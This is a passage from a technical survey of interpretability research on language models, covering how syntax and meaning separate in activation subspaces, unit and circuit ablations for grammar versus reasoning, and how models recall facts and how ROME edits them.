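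The removal of meaning is incomplete, since at the best layer 66% of the sentences in DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen could still be matched to their paraphrases. Shared English words may explain part of this, because "must", "the" and "rules" appear in both versions of our example and an average over six other languages wouldn't capture them well. Even in the central layers, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length.

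Acevedo and colleagues made all of these removals on recorded vectors. They did not put the altered vectors back into the model and have it continue generating text, so we don't know whether a model without the syntactic centroid would make grammatical mistakes.

### One set of axes for every sentence

A semantic centroid belongs to a single sentence, and a researcher needs translations of that sentence to find it. A part of the network that handled meaning would have to work for every sentence. Saha and colleagues looked for something closer to this, a fixed change of axes that gathers syntax into one block of coordinates and meaning into another. If $h$ is the vector of a sentence, they look for a matrix $Q$ such that

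$$Qh = [\,z_{\text{syn}},\; z_{\text{sem}},\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

where the residual block $z_{\text{res}}$ holds whatever belongs to neither.

They restrict $Q$ at three levels. A permutation can only reorder the units, so it succeeds only if separate units carry syntax and meaning. A rotation can mix units but preserves lengths and angles. An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the space, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches. The levels are nested, because every permutation here also counts as a rotation and every rotation as an invertible map, so the most restricted level that works shows how the network arranges the two functions. In the two-neuron network, no permutation would separate number from city, but a rotation by 45 degrees would.

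To find $Q$, they used 3,900 pairs of sentences with the same meaning from a Microsoft collection of paraphrases. For each pair, Gemini wrote another sentence with the same grammatical template and different content. The training is contrastive, which means that it pulls matched sentences together and pushes others apart. For the syntactic block, the loss on sentence $x_i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_{\text{syn}}(x_i), z_{\text{syn}}(x_i^+))/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_{\text{syn}}(x_i), z_{\text{syn}}(x_j^-))/\tau)}$$

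Here $x_i^+$ is the sentence with the same template, the $x_j^-$ are other sentences, "sim" measures the similarity of two vectors, and the constant $\tau$ controls how much weight the loss gives to the most similar $x_j^-$. The semantic block uses the same loss, but with the paraphrase as $x_i^+$.

The test used 627 sentences from a brain-imaging study, each with 70 new paraphrases and 70 new sentences on the same template. In the syntactic test, one same-template sentence must be nearer to the original than any of the 70 paraphrases. In the semantic test, one paraphrase must be nearer than any of the 70 same-template sentences. The score for syntax is the syntactic block's accuracy minus the semantic block's accuracy, divided by the syntactic block's accuracy. The score for meaning uses the same formula with the two blocks swapped. The results for Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million parameters,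 are below.

| Permitted change of axes | Syntax, nearest neighbour | Meaning, nearest neighbour | Syntax, nearest ten | Meaning, nearest ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| invertible map | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Most of the improvement comes from rotation, so the main obstacle in this model is that single units mix syntax and meaning. Stretching the space adds little here, but it helped more in GPT-2 XL, where the nearest-neighbour score for meaning rose from 0.48 with a rotation to 0.79 with an invertible map. Permutation scored 0.00 on both tests in GPT-2 XL.

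The scores are ratios, so a block can score highly without being accurate. A score of 0.94 could come from accuracies of 96% and 6%, or from 32% and 2%. The meaning half of the test is also the easier one. As Saha and colleagues acknowledge, paraphrases often share many words, whereas the competing sentences have different content, so a block that recorded only vocabulary could do well on this half. This might explain why they found a clear separation at every layer of GPT-2 XL, while Acevedo and colleagues found little similarity between paraphrases in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3.

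They also used the two blocks to predict activity in the brain's language areas, much as Caucheteux and colleagues had done with their averages. The semantic block predicted it better than the syntactic block, but the original, undivided vectors predicted it best.

### A full double dissociation

The language-model results rest on retrieval, but the recurrent networks in the same study show how much ablation can add. In one experiment, ten small networks received noisy motion and colour signals and a cue indicating which one to report. Saha and colleagues used an invertible map to find subspaces for motion and colour, then set one subspace to zero at every step while the network ran. The table gives the average accuracy; guessing would give 50%.

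| Removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Each removal reduces performance on one task almost to chance and barely affects the other. The paper's index of double dissociation is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if that is negative. Here it is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or about 0.28. Permutations and rotations scored almost zero in these networks. The last row shows that both tasks also depend on what lies outside the two subspaces, so the subspaces are not complete submodels.

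For comparison, the researchers used regression to find the single axis along which the network's activity best predicted the motion signal, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 (1 would be perfect). Deleting this axis, or the corresponding one for colour, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not need the axis to do the task even though the information was readable there. The same could be true of the centroids in DeepSeek-V3 and the two blocks in Pythia. Testing this would require removing them while the model is producing text and checking whether its grammar fails while its grasp of meaning survives, and the reverse. Saha and colleagues call behavioural tests of this kind a natural next step.

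A method that trains a map to separate two things might create the separation it reports if the map is flexible enough. Saha and colleagues tested for this in the motion and colour networks. Random maps with the same amount of stretching had an average index of 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers had 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real maps. The index also never exceeded 0.052 when one task was to compare two stimuli and the other was to make the same comparison after a delay. The method should find little separation between tasks this similar, so the low index gives some weight to the separation it finds elsewhere.

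None of these controls involved a language model, though. The method assigns syntax and meaning different coordinates from the start, so the lack of overlap between the two blocks proves nothing. The evidence is that the blocks remain selective on sentences from a different collection. This shows something about what one can read from the vectors, but Gemini wrote the same-template sentences for both training and testing, so the map could have learned to recognise some pattern in Gemini's writing.

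### Whether a template is syntax

Both studies define syntax with templates, which are sequences of parts of speech, but sentences with the same sequence can have different parse trees. Acevedo and colleagues give the example of "I ate the mango with a spoon" and "I liked the twist in the plot", where "with a spoon" describes the eating and "in the plot" describes the twist. They checked examples of every template by hand and found that each template tended to have a single structure in practice. They also point out that their design only requires different templates to have different structures.

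This shows that the vectors reflect something that varies with structure, but not that they contain a syntax tree. A model that only kept an ordered list of word classes would also place twins close together, and such a list would also explain why similarity drops when the researchers discard word order. The structural probe is better evidence of a tree, because it has to reproduce distances in the tree that differ from distances in the sentence.

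Templates also carry some meaning. All sentences that share a template with "We must carefully observe the rules" have a modal verb and an adverb, so they tend to be about what someone can or should do, and how. Other templates fix the tense. The sentence groups used by Saha and colleagues have a similar problem. One group includes "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". Same-template sentences in their test set rarely have the same word in the same position, but these two share "through", "their" and "when", and both describe what an animal does with part of its body. A subspace that groups them together might reflect small words or a type of event as well as grammar.

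Even the syntax that the structural probe finds depends on the words. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) applied the probe to five models and scored each grammatical relation separately. It was very good at linking a passive verb to its auxiliary, as in "was eaten", and poor at linking a main clause to an adverbial one, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Two factors predicted most of the difference. The probe did worse when the related words were further apart in the sentence, and when the relation's head words (those on which the other words depend) were more varied in meaning, as judged by their embeddings. How often a relation occurred did not explain the difference. Deleting the subspace that such a probe finds would therefore probably damage some grammatical relations much more than others.

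## Grammar units, and whether language is separate from reasoning

Other researchers have removed single units or connections, rather than subspaces, from language models while the models were running. They also asked the broader question of whether a model can lose its command of language and keep its ability to reason, or the reverse.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowing which sounds can make up a word, how words change their endings, how they combine into sentences, and what individual words mean. Functional competence is using language to get things done, which takes abilities that are not specific to language, such as logic, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people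 think. For example, "The keys is waiting for you in Rome", written about a flat in Paris, contains a formal error ("is" instead of "are") and a functional error (the wrong city).

The distinction between language and reasoning comes from neuroscience. To find the brain's language network, researchers scan people while they read sentences and lists of made-up words, and mark the regions that respond more to the sentences. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) summarises evidence that these regions respond to speech as well as writing, in many languages, and to word meaning as much as to syntax, but not to mathematics, music, computer code or reasoning about other people's beliefs. *Large Language Models* (2023) describes further evidence from brain damage, using Mahowald and colleagues' example of people with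 aphasia, who can have a limited command of grammar and still compose music or solve logic puzzles.

Some neuroscientists think this picture relies too heavily on brain scans, and others doubt that it makes sense to separate formal from functional language use at all. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) allows that adults may use different mechanisms for the two, but argues that language and thought need not have developed separately, and that language may influence kinds of thought that tests of people with aphasia leave out. The dispute affects the definition of formal competence, which Mahowald and colleagues identify with the computations in the human language network. Researchers can still look for a similar division in a model, as Hanna and colleagues do without taking a position on the brain.

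Mahowald and colleagues wrote about models that were fluent but often reasoned badly. They suggested that models might improve if the two kinds of competence were as separate in them as in the brain, whether by design or through training. Models have since become much better at reasoning. The six that Han and colleagues tested averaged 85% accuracy on language tasks and 81% on physical reasoning, the weakest of four domains. Uneven performance therefore no longer gives much indication of whether the two are separate, and researchers have to look inside the models.

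### Finding units by contrast

In 2025 AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the brain-scanning procedure, known as a functional localiser, to language models. They ran sentences and lists of non-words through a model, recorded the activation of every unit, and picked the units that best distinguished the two. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, use the same procedure and describe how it ranks units. For each unit, they take the size of its activation on the last token of every input, ignoring the sign, and compute

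$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n_a + s_b^2/n_b}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages for the two kinds of input, $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of inputs. If a unit averages 2.0 on 500 inputs of one kind and 1.7 on 500 of the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, then $t$ is 0.3/0.063, or about 4.7. The units with the highest values are the candidates.

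In the final step, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed their top units by setting the activations to zero. This impaired the model's language more than removing an equal number of unselective units. The selected units also predicted brain recordings better than random units did. Results were mixed when the researchers used localisers for reasoning.

A follow-up weakened the case that models have separate units for reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for units that handle theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. They contrasted ten stories in which a character has a false belief with ten in which a photograph is out of date. To find units for mathematics, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also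 process images. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than zeroing random units or the 1% that responded least. On one set of mathematics problems, zeroing the least responsive units lowered accuracy the most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, zeroing the units from the arithmetic contrast lowered accuracy more than zeroing those from the stories. Many of the top units may have ranked highly by chance, because most of these models have more than 100,000 units and ten stories of each kind is a very small sample for ranking them.

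### Units for 67 grammatical phenomena

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used far more material, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 phenomena in English grammar. The sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical, as in "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each phenomenon, in each of seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they selected the 1% of residual-stream units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

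The selection was stable. When they split the pairs for a phenomenon into halves and repeated the procedure on each, the two resulting sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Two random sets of that size would share 1%. The overlap was also only 1.03% when they used only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random.

To test whether the units matter, they zeroed the units found on one half of the pairs and checked on the other half how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The loss varied widely between models, from 20.9 points for Gemma and 12.7 for Mistral to only 0.8 for DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss would be 3.9 points. The phenomena with the most stable units did not show the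 largest losses, so a unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error without doing much to help the model avoid one.

Most phenomena had their own units. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and phenomena that linguists place in the same category, such as the uses of quantifiers, often shared few units. Agreement was the main exception. Pairs of phenomena involving a determiner and its noun ("these keys") shared 69% of their units on average, those involving a subject and its verb shared 40%, and those involving words like "herself" shared 23%. The three kinds of agreement also overlapped with each other by 15% to 23%, but with other grammatical phenomena by only 6% to 8%. Agreement units in English overlapped with those in Russian by 10% and with those in Chinese by 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units.

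Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for language models, but one of their controls complicates this. They replaced a noun or verb in each grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence odd but still grammatical, and looked for units that responded to the substitution. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. The researchers stress that this is lower than the overlap among kinds of agreement, but it is also about twice the overlap between agreement and other grammar. Some "agreement units" may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

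Because the units are coordinates, overlap between two sets of them is also an uncertain guide to whether two phenomena use the same mechanism. In the two-neuron network, number and city shared both neurons, an overlap of 100%, yet had separate directions, and the same could happen in the residual stream. Kryvosheieva and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that other bases might reveal different structure.

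Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, studied the feed-forward layers instead, where units are more natural to study. They searched Llama-3-8B for neurons that help predict a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and found them in every layer. This too suggests that grammar has no single location.

### Circuits for ten tasks

A localiser finds units that respond to a contrast, but does not show that those units are enough to perform any task. Hanna and colleagues therefore compared circuits, which must reproduce the model's behaviour with the rest of the network disabled. They chose ten tasks that five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters can do reasonably well.

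The five formal tasks are making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun, choosing between "ever" and "never", naming the category a thing belongs to ("Roses are a type of flower"), and forming the plural of an invented noun ("one trult", "two trults"). The five functional tasks are working out who received an object, which object is in which box, what colour an object is, what year a war that began in 1842 could have ended, and what a country's capital is.

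Each input has a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. For "The keys on the cabinet", it is "The key on the cabinet". The score $m$ is, for this task, the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. The nodes of the network are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge carries the output of one node to the input of a later one. To find out how much an edge matters, one could give it the value it has on the corrupted input and see how far the score falls, but a model has too many edges to test one at a time. Hanna and colleagues estimate the effect of the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

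$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v m$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and corrupted inputs, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient, which measures how much the score changes for a small change in the input to $v$. The product is large if the output of $u$ changes a lot in a direction that strongly affects the score. Because the gradient varies, they compute it at several points between the two inputs.

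They then keep the edges with the largest estimated effects, feed corrupted values through all the others, and measure faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m_C$ is the circuit's score, $m$ is the full model's, and $m_\emptyset$ is the score when everything is corrupted. If the full model scores 0.9 and the corrupted one −0.8, a circuit that scores 0.65 has a faithfulness of 1.45/1.7, or about 0.85. That was the threshold: for each task, they took the smallest circuit that reached 85%. These circuits are small, from 0.7% of the model's edges for verb agreement to 3.0% for the colour task.

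### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is the value of $F$ for one task's circuit on another task.

Overlap and faithfulness can give opposite answers. Suppose the circuits for verb agreement, invented plurals and capitals have ten edges each. The agreement and plural circuits share only two edges, so their overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. But those two edges carry the information that a noun is plural, and they account for 70% of the score on the plural task. The agreement and capital circuits share six edges that pass general information about the text from layer to layer, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. However, the agreement circuit lacks the edge that brings "France"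 to the end of the sentence. When this circuit is tested on the capital of France, that edge has its corrupted value, "Italy", and the answer comes out as "Rome". Agreement therefore looks closer to capitals by overlap but closer to plurals by faithfulness, because its circuit scores 0 on capitals and about 0.7 on plurals, assuming that the effects of the edges simply add up.

The real results, which are medians over pairs of tasks, also differ between the two measures. The last row has two faithfulness values, one for each circuit when tested on the other's task.

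| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| one of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 |

The circuits for formal tasks overlap with one another barely more than they overlap with the circuits for functional tasks. Random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.01, so the circuits do have something in common, but it is much the same for every pair. Every circuit includes all the feed-forward blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call a backbone that runs through the whole model. Excluding the edges that every circuit shares cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Even two tasks without any sentences, symbolic arithmetic and copying a random token, overlapped with the formal tasks by 0.09, so the overlap does not arise merely because the functional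 tasks use words.

Cross-task faithfulness does separate the formal tasks from the functional ones. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could solve them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The result was clearer when they built circuits from whole nodes or single neurons instead of edges. Naming capitals fell outside both groups, which is an early sign that recalling a fact may differ from other kinds of functional competence.

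They consider cross-task faithfulness a valid and important measure because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most. That is a good reason to trust the ranking of the pairs, but the values are low. A typical formal circuit recovers 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, compared with at least 85% on its own task, so the five tasks do not share a single grammar module. The low values may exaggerate the differences, though, because a circuit that lacks one essential link can score close to zero even if the rest of the mechanism is the same.

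### Outliers and the ranking of units

Hanna and colleagues also criticise the localiser studies. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and recording these values less precisely can be enough to ruin a model. If a localiser selects such units, zeroing them will damage all of the model's abilities, including language, and the experimenter may mistake this for the loss of a language network.

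The formula for $t$ partly addresses the criticism. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so large activations alone do not give a unit a high rank. A unit with very large activations can still rank high if they differ slightly but consistently between the two kinds of input, and zeroing it would then do far more damage than its small response to grammar would suggest.

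Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked this by setting each unit to its average value instead of zero. Accuracy then fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random units, so the difference shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1. Five of the seven models have average activations very close to zero, which makes the two methods nearly identical for them, so most of the change presumably comes from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. Removing more units also shrinks the difference. With 5% of units zeroed, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for the selected units and 12.7 for random ones. The selected units matter more than random units in every version of the test, but how much more depends heavily on how the experimenter removes them.

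A large drop in performance can be uninformative when the damage to a model is extreme. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 1% of weights in Qwen2.5-7B that mattered across several languages. The model's perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, at most a few hundred thousand, so the damaged model did worse than uniform guessing. Probes for sentence structure did worse afterwards, but damage on this scale would harm almost any ability.

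Results can also depend on how the experimenter ranks the units. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited several claims about brain-like structure in 17 models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They tested localisation with Chinese and English rather than grammar and reasoning, but the method is the same. They ranked feed-forward neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the loss, and zeroed the top ones for each language. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five models, which therefore showed a full double dissociation.

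They then ranked the neurons by how much more strongly they fire for one language than the other, and tested nine models. Both the Chinese and the English neurons were now selective in seven of these. A neuron can fire strongly for a language without contributing much to the model's predictions in it, so the top neurons in the two rankings may differ.

Chinese may be more fragile in these models, which could explain part of the asymmetry. If any lesion raised the loss on Chinese by some extra amount, the Chinese neurons would look more selective and the English neurons less selective by that same amount. Adding the two selectivity scores cancels this effect. The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models under the first ranking, which is good evidence for some separation between the languages. It does not prove that each language has its own neurons, because one large positive score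 can outweigh a negative one. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the scores were +9.8 for Chinese and −0.7 for English.

Comparisons across studies are risky for the same reason. Kryvosheieva and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by activation, while Hanna and colleagues used estimated effects. The localisers for mathematics and theory of mind may have failed because the models have no separate units for these abilities, or because activation was the wrong way to look for them.

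### Lesions across 46 tasks

Han and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the second explanation is at least partly right. They ranked feed-forward neurons by their estimated effect on each of 46 tasks and found separate groups for social reasoning, physical reasoning, and formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. For the top 0.1% of neurons for a task, they replaced each neuron's activation with its value on an altered version of the problem, which keeps the activation within a normal range. Zeroing the neurons or setting them to their average activations gave similar results, so outlier units are an unlikely explanation. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on tasks other than the one used to choose the neurons.

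| Neurons chosen for | Loss in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation across several domains, and the models' written answers fit it. After losing language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned correctly, and after losing neurons for physical reasoning, they drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Removing one task's neurons still considerably harmed performance on other tasks in its domain, perhaps because the tasks share a few important neurons, as in the example with the plural edges.

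GPT-2, a much weaker model, did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, yet its neurons still showed the broad division between language and everything else. Some of this division may therefore come from how the tasks differ as texts, since GPT-2 had no successful reasoning to separate from its grammar. Its neurons did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues take this, along with its poor performance, as a sign that the groups in the larger models reflect real computation rather than differences in vocabulary between the tasks. A separate control for the similarity of the prompts suggests that the wording does not explain all of the overlap between neurons.

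The reasoning tasks also limit what we can learn from lesioning the language neurons. People with aphasia can demonstrate their reasoning on puzzles that use no words, but the models' tasks depended on written descriptions, such as one of a lake or a quarrel between colleagues. The models still answered almost as well after the lesion, so they must have still been able to interpret the descriptions. The lesioned neurons seem to be needed for choosing the correct form of a word, and much less for understanding a sentence.

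## Single facts and attempts to edit them

The capitals task gave some evidence that models use a separate mechanism to recall facts. Facts are also convenient to study because each has a right answer, and researchers can check whether changing one affects others. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, in "Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is "Space Needle", the relation is "is in the city of" and the object is "Seattle".

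### Feed-forward layers as memories

In 2021 Mor Geva and other researchers proposed that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories. Such a layer has two matrices. If we leave out rescaling, its output for a vector $h$ is

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h) = \sum_i \sigma(w_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, $w_i$ is row $i$ of the first matrix and $v_i$ is column $i$ of the second. Each $w_i$ is a key. When $h$ resembles it, unit $i$ becomes active and the layer adds the value $v_i$ to the residual stream. One unit might respond to the names of Seattle landmarks, for instance, and add a vector that raises the score of "Seattle".

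The formula does not require one unit per fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole second matrix as the memory. The key is then the full pattern of unit activations, $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)$, and the value is the vector that the matrix produces from it. On this view, many units can contribute to one fact, and each can also contribute to many others.

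### How a model recalls the city of a landmark

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to combine the name of the tower with the request for a place. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) do this, using about 1,200 correctly completed prompts per model. The paper describes three steps.

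The first takes place at the last token of the subject, "Needle", where the early feed-forward layers add information about the tower. To see what a vector contains, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the model's last matrix, as if no layers were left, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, almost half of the top 50 were distinctive words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's initial token vectors in GPT-2. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at this token reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

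In the second step, the relation reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to particular words over a window of several layers. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The subject's effect came at later layers, so the relation arrives first. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports the same order in sets of controlled prompts. The relation began to control the output 10 to 16 tested layers before the subject did, or 31% to 44% of the network's depth.

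In the third step, extraction, attention heads at the last token read the enriched vector at "Needle" and write "Seattle" into the last token's stream. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the top-scoring token in attention's contribution was the model's final answer in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The heads do more than copy the top-scoring token from the subject's vector, where the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head already linked the subject to the answer. Part of the link between the Space Needle and Seattle may therefore be in attention weights rather than in the feed-forward memories.

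The steps are less separate than this description suggests. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some information about the subject had already moved to the relation's words before information from those words reached the last token. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading a vector through the last matrix gives only an approximation, and a poor one in early layers.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

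Meng and colleagues had already tried to find where a model stores a fact, using a method they call causal tracing. The researcher runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researcher records all its internal vectors. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, the researcher keeps the noise but restores one vector to its recorded value. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much that vector matters.

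In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At this token, restoring feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention contributions only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve properties of the subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

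They tested this by rewriting facts in the weights, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME changes only $W$, the second feed-forward matrix of one middle layer. It first computes a key $k_*$ for the tower, which is the average pattern of unit activations at "Needle" when 50 short random texts precede the name. It then searches for a value $v_*$, an output of the layer at "Needle" that would make the model answer "Paris". The search penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, ROME replaces $W$ with

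$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $Wk_*$ is the layer's present output for the tower, so $v_* - Wk_*$ is the correction needed. The columns of $K$ are the keys of other text, and the matrix $C = KK^\top$ measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the heavily used directions, so the edit relies more on the others. The denominator scales the change so that $\hat W k_*$ equals $v_*$ exactly. The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is a column times a row.

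A small example shows what $C$ does. Suppose keys have two numbers and the output is a single number, +1 for Seattle and −1 for Paris. Let $W = (1, 0)$ and $k_* = (1, 1)$, so the tower's output is +1. The memory also holds four facts with the key (1, 0) and one with the key (0, 1), so $C$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the denominator is 1.25, and $\Lambda = -2/1.25 = -1.6$. The new matrix is (0.6, −1.6), which gives the intended output of −1 for the tower. The output for the four facts falls from 1 to 0.6. Without $C$, the new matrix would be (0, −1), and their output would fall to 0. But using $C$ increases the error on the single fact with the key (0, 1), whose output moves from 0 to −1.6, compared with −1 without $C$.

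To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. They counted how often an edit made the new answer more likely than the old one, both in the original wording and in paraphrases. They also checked whether the model still favored the old answer for related subjects where it should remain true, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits.

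| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred in paraphrases | Old answer preferred for related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed to carry it over to new wordings, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, and its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same. The test for a successful edit is lenient, though, because the new answer only has to become more likely than the old one. After a ROME edit, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage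 points in the original wording but 62.7 in paraphrases.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which is also where causal tracing had located the facts. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict where an edit will succeed. Editing can change a fact even at layers where tracing shows little evidence that the model stores it. Agreement on average does not mean that tracing predicts where a particular fact is easiest to edit, because all facts might be easiest to edit in the same few layers, wherever their own traces peak.

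This is less surprising given that all the layers add to one stream and the search for $v_*$ accounts for what the other layers add. Suppose six middle layers each contribute +1 towards "Seattle", and a later attention head reads the total. Changing any one layer's contribution from +1 to −11 brings the total to −6, so an edit would work equally well in any of the six. The other five would still contribute +1 each, so the edit would outweigh the old fact without removing it.

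ROME can also edit a matrix that didn't hold the fact beforehand. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a non-transformer architecture, points out that the method can treat any linear transformation as an associative memory. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can influence the answer, not that it stored the fact. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

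Causal tracing may still correctly show where a model's normal computation passes. It tests where restoring a vector repairs a damaged answer, which is different from testing where new weights can impose another answer. Neither result alone is a reliable guide to deleting a fact, since the model may have a second way to retrieve it.

### What an edit does to other facts

A person who learns that the Space Needle has moved to Paris will also conclude that it is now in France. A benchmark called RippleEdits tests whether edited models update related facts in this way. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of an edit that adds a new sibling for the musician Prince. When asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the edited model should give the new sibling's profession. It should also name the new sibling when the question refers to Prince as "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder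 of Paisley Park Records". Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes two further tests. One checks whether the model also updates facts that follow logically from the edit, and the other checks whether it still gives other correct answers to the same question.

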